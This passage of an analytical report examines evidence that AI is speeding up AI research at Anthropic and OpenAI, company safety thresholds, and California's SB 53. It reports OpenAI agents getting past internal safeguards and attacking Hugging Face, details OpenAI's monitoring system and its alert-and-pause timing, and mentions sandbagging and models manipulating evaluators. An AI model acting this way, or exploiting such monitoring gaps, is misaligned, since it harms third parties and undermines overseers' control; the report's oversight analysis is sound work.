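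There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. METR relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

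Still, Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report of August, the company put the speed-up below 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards also involves a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning level.

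The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly strong, because nearly every method METR tried gave a figure clearly above 1. The evidence for a doubling is weaker, and the claim that AI caused most of it depends largely on trusting people who have seen the data.

### What pretraining loss adds

A different kind of evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If a model gives the real next tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss is

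loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Perplexity is e raised to the model's average cross-entropy loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that progress in training better predictors is central to progress in AI, and publishes the company's own record of that progress.

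In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

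Standard scaling laws suggest that the fall in loss should slow. They describe loss as a power of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed fraction of the remaining loss. If that fraction were 11%, a loss of 1.00 would fall by 0.11 and then by about 0.10. A sevenfold acceleration therefore needs another explanation, such as better methods or a sudden large increase in compute.

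gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, proposes an ordinary one. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and around March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human research and then caught up on compute with a few larger runs.

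The size of the fall is a partial test of the catch-up explanation. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.078 in six months, which would take about three and a half years at the old rate, so two years of delayed progress at the old rate would not be enough to explain it. But the stall made the old rate unusually low, and gw also attributes part of the fall to larger runs, so the explanation remains plausible. If it is right, the curve should flatten again once OpenAI has caught up. If AI is driving the change, the steep fall could continue, and Pachocki considers it conceivable that AI will bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

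Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Broader measures don't show the same break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could become much better at prediction and still gain less than another model from writing out a long chain of reasoning.

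Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold used in some laws. The larger contribution from algorithms makes faster research more consequential, because researchers produce algorithms. Chips remain important because researchers need them to test those algorithms.

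### From labour uplift to acceleration

Two short calculations show how a labour uplift of 5 or 10 can go with an acceleration of only 2.

If AI makes 90% of a researcher's work 10 times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, a week's work takes 0.9/10 + 0.1 = 0.19 of a week. By Amdahl's law, the labour uplift is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The unassisted tenth now takes up more than half of the researcher's time. Even if AI did the other 90% instantly, the uplift could not exceed 10.

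By the same rule, the twelvefold uplift that some Anthropic staff report is possible only if AI speeds up at least 92% of the work. In Anthropic's August index, people did most or all of the work for just under 10% of tasks. If those tasks take 8% of staff time and get no help from AI, the limit is 12.5, and AI would have to finish nearly everything else almost instantly for staff to reach 12. A twelvefold gain therefore looks high as an average for the whole company. The index doesn't rule it out, because the 10% is a share of tasks rather than hours, and AI helps a little with many of the tasks that people mostly do.

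The other calculation works backwards from acceleration to labour uplift, following Cotra. The growth rates of training compute and compute multipliers add up, because capability is their product. Suppose that multipliers supplied 60% of progress before the acceleration and training compute supplied 40%. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, a doubling of the total requires

0.4 + 0.6*k* = 2

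where *k* is how many times faster the multipliers must grow. The answer is about 2.7.

Researchers find multipliers with labour and with compute for experiments. If both matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each:

*k* = √(labour × experiment compute)

AI adds labour but not chips, so if experiment compute stays at the level it would have reached without AI, labour must rise by a factor of 2.7², or about 7. Cotra puts *k* at 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to multipliers supplying between half and two-thirds of progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra estimates a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

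The calculation squares the starting figure, so small changes in it have a large effect. The table uses the same 60% share and equal weights.

| Acceleration due to AI | Growth in compute multipliers | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 19 |

The accelerations that METR would not find surprising therefore imply that labour increases by a factor of between roughly 2 and 19. These factors also depend on the weights given to labour and compute. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. With those weights, a doubling of capabilities needs a labour uplift of about 6 instead of 7. Kwa's own figure for a doubling is 3.5, mainly because that calculation is for doubling the pace of research and leaves out the contribution of training compute to the final model.

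Cotra then raises the estimate because easy discoveries come first, so after several months of faster progress each new multiplier takes more work to find. A company could formerly keep pace by steadily hiring more people and buying more chips. To maintain a doubled pace, the help from AI has to keep growing, and Cotra guesses that the uplift needed today is about 10. An uplift of 10 means that each researcher gets ten working days for every calendar day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve much less, since they would duplicate work and have to coordinate.

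Cotra notes that this agrees well with the twelvefold gain that staff report. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because one figure comes from informal self-reports and the other could easily be 3 or 20. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

### When gains compound

A company can double its research pace once and then stay at that pace. Gains compound only if each improvement raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement.

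Suppose each generation of models multiplies research output by *a*, and each improvement takes *b* times as much work as the previous one of the same size. If one improvement took time *T*, the next takes *T* × *b*/*a*. Progress speeds up when *a* is larger than *b* and slows down when *a* is smaller.

| | 1st gain | 2nd gain | 3rd gain | 4th gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output up 50%, difficulty up 30% | 6 months | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 3.9 months |
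| Output up 30%, difficulty up 50% | 6 months | 6.9 months | 8.0 months | 9.2 months |

In both rows, AI gets better at research and helps build its successor, but only the upper row leads to an intelligence explosion. If nothing changed, an unlimited number of gains in that row would take a total of 45 months. That is impossible, so a real process must eventually reach a limit. Because the formula leaves out that limit, it can show which way progress is heading but not where it stops.

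Growth in other inputs makes it harder to tell whether the gains from AI compound. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which alone multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 each year. With enough new chips, even a company in the lower row could see its progress speed up, and outsiders might mistake this for a self-sustaining loop. To tell the difference, researchers would have to estimate what progress would have been with the same chips and no AI help, and METR's evidence on this is redacted.

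The evidence that AI's speedup of research is growing is weaker than the evidence that the speedup exists. In some of their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. If both figures are right, the extra progress due to AI more than tripled in six months. But the May figure is an estimate, and the November figure comes from METR's uncertain attribution. If the May figure were 0.2 too low and the November figure 0.2 too high, most of the increase would disappear.

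### Limits on the loop

The most obvious limit is compute for experiments. The square-root formula assumes that better or faster researchers can always make up for a shortage of chips, at a declining rate. Economists call an input a complement when this substitution is difficult, as with left and right shoes. Kwa uses a more general formula that allows for this when comparing coding with other work, and the same formula can describe labour and compute. If they are fairly strong complements, one version gives

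*k* = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

With compute unchanged, even infinite labour could only double the pace of discovery.

| Labour uplift, with compute unchanged | Pace if labour can replace compute | Pace if they are strong complements |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

METR's estimate helps to choose here, because an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 requires multipliers to grow 2.2 times as fast, which is more than the last column allows. So if METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, compute is not yet such a tight limit at Anthropic. At the low end of METR's range, an acceleration of 1.3 requires multipliers to grow only 1.5 times as fast, which a labour uplift of 3 could achieve even with strong complements. Faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments could also explain the result, because METR's confident finding is about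 training compute.

There is some direct evidence that skill can replace compute. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts while using less than half as much compute on experiments. But these were 40-hour tasks on a single chip, and researchers may find it harder to cut back on the experiments that test whether an idea works at full size.

Time is a separate limit, because even smarter researchers can't make some experiments run faster. According to outside estimates that gw cites, the largest training runs take three to four months. If every new generation needed a three-month run, a company could train at most four generations in a row in a year, even if its researchers thought a hundred times faster. But a company doesn't have to start from random weights for every improvement. It can also improve a finished model through reinforcement learning, change its scaffold,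 or use new compute multipliers to shorten the next run, though these options only ease the time limit.

The other main obstacle is tasks that are hard to automate, because Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup according to the share of work done without AI. The usual reply is that this share can shrink. If it fell to 1%, research could go up to 100 times faster. A forecast of compounding gains therefore assumes that AI will keep taking over the remaining tasks, including choosing what to work on, where it has so far been weakest.

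The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that the loop could overcome such obstacles. Only thousands of researchers work on the leading models, while a company could run enough copies of an AI researcher to add the equivalent of millions. Those copies would help build better successors, and the workforce would grow again. Based on preliminary evidence, the paper considers it possible that this would compress years of progress into months, despite diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

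The number of copies probably overstates the effect. As Cotra's comparison with ten working days suggests, a million researchers would get far less done than one researcher who is a million times as fast. The copies also run on chips that a company could otherwise use for experiments. But they have advantages over people, since they can work all night, share notes instantly and start with identical knowledge. Even if a million copies did the work of far fewer researchers, that could still be a very large increase over a few thousand.

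*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding carries some weight because the team saw internal data on the subject. However, it covers only one year at one company, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A bottleneck may also become visible only after everything else has sped up, as happened with human code review.

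### How far forecasts disagree

Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation of the current trend leads to superintelligence within a year, if acceleration compounds. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions that AI will speed up researchers more and more, and that chips and slow experiments won't hold them back much.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods to forecast when there would be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

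| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Straight line through recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, given an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

All of the group's members now expect such a system in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use much of the same Anthropic data and most would be wrong if METR's estimate were too high. Three of the four don't model any further speed-up from automation, so they would be too conservative if gains compound, but self-reports may be too optimistic.

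The forecasts have also changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November at under 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa used a simple model in February to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. Forecasters who revise their forecasts by years because of one assessment are taking the evidence seriously, but they could have to make equally large revisions again.

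Before these measurements, at the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, participants with strong opinions mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found broad agreement that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for, but no agreement on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. They also doubted that new data would settle the disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works.

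The doubling in METR's assessment could be the start of an explosion, or a one-time gain from automating the easier tasks, followed by a plateau as the hard ones limit the pace. Data from 2027 should be more informative. If AECI's slope increases again while compute for training and experiments keeps growing at its old rate, the plateau will be much harder to defend. If the slope returns to its earlier value even though agents do more of the work, that will be strong evidence against compounding.

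## The limits companies have set for automated AI research

Some developers have set capability thresholds for automated AI research, which are levels of ability or acceleration at which they have said they will do more to prevent harm. They set these thresholds without waiting to learn whether the gains from automation compound. The companies write the policies themselves, decide when they have crossed a threshold, and can change the wording.

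Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had its current thresholds since April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The levels given below for Google DeepMind come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

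### Thresholds in three policies

| Company and level | Trigger | What it measures | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Replaced labour | Security projects, fuller monitoring, alignment tests, published risk reports |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation | Pace | The same |
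| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Added labour | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Ability or pace | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Pace | Stronger security and a safety review |
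| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Replaced labour | Still stronger security and a safety review |

A company can reach one kind of threshold without the other. Suppose agents could replace a whole Google research team, but the team's output barely changed because the agents had to wait for the same slow experiments. Google would then have reached its automation level but not its acceleration level. If agents made every researcher much faster but could replace nobody, Google might reach only the acceleration level.

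Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times the training compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which together have the effect of nine times the compute. Because progress multiplies, a year at double the rate would have the effect of 9 × 9, or 81 times the compute.

OpenAI's Critical level is much further away, at least when measured by pace. A step like the one from its o1 model to o3 would have to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace would have to last for several months. Under the square-root formula used earlier for labour and compute, with compute multipliers supplying 60% of progress, a fivefold acceleration needs a labour uplift of about 59, compared with about 7 for a doubling. A company working at three times its old pace could be well past Anthropic's threshold but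 far short of OpenAI's. Google's acceleration level has no number, so the company has to decide what counts as substantial.

OpenAI's two levels also apply at different times. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must reduce the risks sufficiently during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The timing matters because automated research mostly happens inside the company and can begin before a release.

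All three companies make these decisions internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who oversee the company's public mission. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing its risks with those from other developers. At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils.

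Other large developers have published safety frameworks that set no threshold for automated AI research. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control.

### How Anthropic's threshold came to be met

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research several times. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 it described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic later explained that this could mean either that capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. The current policy uses the first meaning, which is much harder to satisfy.

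The July revision dealt with a less obvious case, in which discoveries have become so hard to make that progress would fall to half its old rate without AI, but AI restores the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided this would not meet the threshold, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect acceleration. The revision suits a threshold meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't account for dependence on AI. In this example, AI would be responsible for half of the company's progress, which could make its work difficult to oversee even at a constant pace.

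Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 was the first full test of this wording. The report covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, partly because Claude had reached the top of the company's best tests of research tasks.

In public, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* quotes a less certain sentence from the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". No available method can distinguish METR's figure of 1.97 from 2. The public wording was therefore misleading mainly about the company's confidence, because it suggested that the speed-up was clearly below the threshold, which Anthropic's own staff doubted.

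Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the acceleration in 2025, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining it into 2026. METR agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR had been more critical of the previous report, the February edition. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

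Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document in which a company tells investors about its business and risks.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
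| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two positions are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Including expected doublings is sensible because a benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have built the faster-improving models, so a company that waited for scores would always act late. On the policy's other trigger, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's whole research staff.

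But outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's expectation. Anthropic did not specify in the amendment which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors learned of it before most people who follow AI safety.

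It is also unclear how METR's estimate compares with the threshold. The policy requires a pace double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, and also double the rate it would expect without that help. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the increase. On these figures, the pace without AI would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18 times the old rate, so AI is making Anthropic only 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6 times as fast. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate for AI to be doubling Anthropic's speed.

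Anthropic's baseline may instead be the older trend, without the later growth in staff and compute. In that case, 1.9 is almost enough. The policy fits either reading, so someone could accept METR's estimate and still disagree with Anthropic's decision.

### What crossing the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. In that state, it would keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. This is meant to keep the company from losing track of parts of its own work as Claude does more of it, a danger Anthropic describes in its prospectus.

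Internal red-teaming, in which a developer attacks its own safeguards to find weaknesses, is largely in place at Anthropic. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its red-teaming goal on October 6, nearly three months early. It built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's protections, and compared the results with those of outsiders it had rewarded for finding jailbreaks. The comparison covered safeguards against biological weapons, so the system may not do as well against other safeguards.

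Security has been harder. In July, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. Anthropic describes the aims in its roadmap as public goals that it will grade itself on rather than hard commitments.

The policy also contains a stricter standard, which Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to meet alone. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a top-tier state couldn't steal its weights and use them to cause a catastrophe, and that its own employees, including the chief executive, couldn't misuse them to do so. It should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic adds that much of the evidence may come from AI systems capable of manipulating it. The people who decide whether a company is safe would then depend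 on analysis by the systems they are judging, so their approval could be in name only.

The requirement for outside review is firmer. If a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and Anthropic removes important information from the public version, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete copy. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish an assessment within 30 days. It must choose reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. But the November decision was about the company's pace and future models, rather than a model that had crossed the threshold. Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 has crossed it, so the requirement may not take effect until a later model does.

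None of the six thresholds directly limits autonomous self-modification. They concern how much AI can do or how fast progress is, so a company could stay below all of them while letting an agent change its successor without approval. Anthropic comes closest to addressing this, though outside its thresholds. Its policy requires risk reports to cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the first amendment, adds that Anthropic has no plans to let Claude design and build later leading models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. The company is considering changing its policy to preserve human control, but until it does, this is a stated plan rather than a rule.

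### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite on February 24, 2026, which removed the commitment to pause regardless of what other companies do.

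The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one developer stops to improve its safety while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three companies creates a 2% chance of catastrophe, for a total of just under 6%. If one of them pauses and the others don't change, the total falls to about 4%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other two by more than about half, to above roughly 3%. That could happen if the company that paused had been setting the standard its rivals followed, but it seems less likely if they copy little from it. Anthropic explains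 in its policy how a pause could backfire, but does not estimate the size of the effect.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic will delay development in two situations if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

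Neither situation is very likely at present. OpenAI and Google have models close to Anthropic's in capability, so clear evidence of a long lead would be difficult to find. A single competitor with weak safeguards, or with safeguards Anthropic can't assess, rules out the other situation. The conditions don't cover the most probable situation, in which several companies have similarly capable models and none knows how safe the others are. Anthropic would still "strongly consider" a pause in such cases, but has not committed to one.

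Anthropic has strong reasons not to stop. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the November 2 amendment lists $895.4 billion in compute commitments, and the company would lose a great deal if the chips it has promised to pay for stood idle. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Chan and Huamani point out that METR was then in the middle of its study of Anthropic's acceleration. His call for everyone to slow down is consistent with the reasoning behind the February change, and it also shows how little the company expects to achieve by slowing down alone.

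In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, predicts that if a leading company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would prefer companies to keep to their thresholds even when they think a particular case "should not count", since commitments that companies abandon whenever it is inconvenient to keep them do little to reassure anyone.

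The evidence for Mowshowitz's prediction is mixed. Anthropic changed the definition of its threshold in April and again in July, as its pace was approaching the limit, and the July change ruled out one way of crossing it. But in November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, when it could easily have cited uncertainty about the data as an excuse to wait. Its next steps will be a better test of the prediction. In the November 10 amendment, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more.

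### OpenAI's ratings and the RSI Index

GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 16.2 percentage points on the RSI Index, OpenAI's test of how well its models do AI research. The Decoder reports that the tasks include tuning kernels and training recipes, and improving another model. Sol has also post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly loose prompt. The instructions covered training settings, the choice of chips, launch scripts and checks on the run. Kathy Shi, a researcher at OpenAI, said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

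Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the family below High for self-improvement, though it treats them as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. The self-improvement rating is compatible with the index, which measures how many research tasks a model can do. The High threshold depends on whether a model helps OpenAI's staff as much as a mid-career engineer would, and no index score corresponds to that level of help.

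OpenAI may have been closer to the High level by the end of the summer. Its agents still needed frequent correction on longer tasks, more than a good mid-career engineer should need. But they were running for about three workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday were worth even a third of an engineer's, the average researcher would already have the equivalent of one full-time assistant.

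*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay about the framework, objects that OpenAI rates itself on self-improvement without outside help. In the system card for GPT-5.5, outside organisations contributed to the tests for biological risk, cybersecurity and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, but none evaluated self-improvement. The essay also criticises the Critical level because OpenAI does not explain what would make a research agent "superhuman", or which protections would be enough for development to resume.

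The objection about outside evaluators is the stronger of the two. Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a rule about systems that don't exist yet, and OpenAI can add detail as those systems get closer. Outside evaluation is already possible, as METR showed at Anthropic, although it took 11 weeks and access to confidential data. It would be most useful for the High level, because whether a model has reached that level depends on how OpenAI's researchers work, which can't be learned from testing the model alone.

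### When OpenAI restricted its own research

OpenAI slowed its research in the summer of 2026 for security reasons, not because any model had crossed a threshold for self-improvement. In July it discovered that its agents had got past internal safeguards and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some outside experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own limits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe attack, such as one that gave control over a computer's operating system.

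OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded by stopping its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened the research environments and extended its monitoring. Some Astra-class runs continued during the pause, mostly to test the new protections.

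Until then, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. Its new system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. They look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent might therefore keep running for an hour after the system detects a possible problem. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, a substantial increase for a company short of chips.

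On August 7, OpenAI further restricted Astra after concluding that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. Many projects had to wait until engineers moved them to the more secure environments. OpenAI later reported that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

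These percentages reveal how the compute was divided, although OpenAI doesn't give the amounts. If *a* is the share that Astra-class models used before the restriction, then

0.85 × 0.592*a* = 0.172(1 − *a*)

and *a* is about 0.25. Out of every 100 chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, about 25 had been working on Astra-class models and 75 on others. A week later the numbers were about 10 and 87, so the total had fallen by only 2%.

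OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving their work to other models, and staff gave similar accounts. One week of data can't show how long the shift lasted. The loss to research was probably larger than 2%, because researchers had presumably been using Astra for the experiments they thought most valuable. But some of what they learned on other models could later help them improve Astra, so the restriction may have slowed Astra's development less than the 59.2% suggests.

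After the July measures, by contrast, compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. On July 20, OpenAI had shut down the container service, which ran code for many kinds of training, and restored it with tighter rules. Researchers can get around a limit on one model by switching to another, but a limit on equipment that all the models share is harder to avoid. The August restriction may be enough to contain one dangerous model, but to slow research as a whole, a company would have to limit total compute or the shared systems.

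OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, which its system card describes as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and the most capable it had made broadly available (OpenAI, 2026). The Critical rating led to stronger protections and delayed the release, but did not prevent it. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while the company did smaller runs to gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

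OpenAI plans to revise the Preparedness Framework to more fully cover training as well as release. It also argues that discussions of the pace of AI should cover what companies do with compute they can no longer use as planned. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved projects into the secure environments, but another company could use such compute to get its next model ready sooner.

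## What the law requires and what outsiders can check

Anthropic has rewritten its own threshold for automated research several times, which no company could do with a statute. It is less clear whether any statute covers this research, because much of it happens before release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the progress charts Anthropic published in December 2026 include unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

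When a company uses an unreleased model to write training code, run experiments and grade data for its successor, the company's legal duties depend on where it does this, how much compute it used to train the model, and whether the law covers internal use.

### California's rules for internal use

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, contains some of the most direct rules. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

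SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The law defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, and it excludes sharing a model mainly so that outsiders can help develop or evaluate it. A model that only the company's own staff and agents use therefore needs no transparency report, even if it builds most of its successor.

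Two other duties do cover internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

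The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may read them. This secrecy is reasonable because the summaries may describe weaknesses in a company's security, but it means the public can't learn whether any of them discusses automated research. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information about safety incidents, but SB 53 does not require a report on the summaries.

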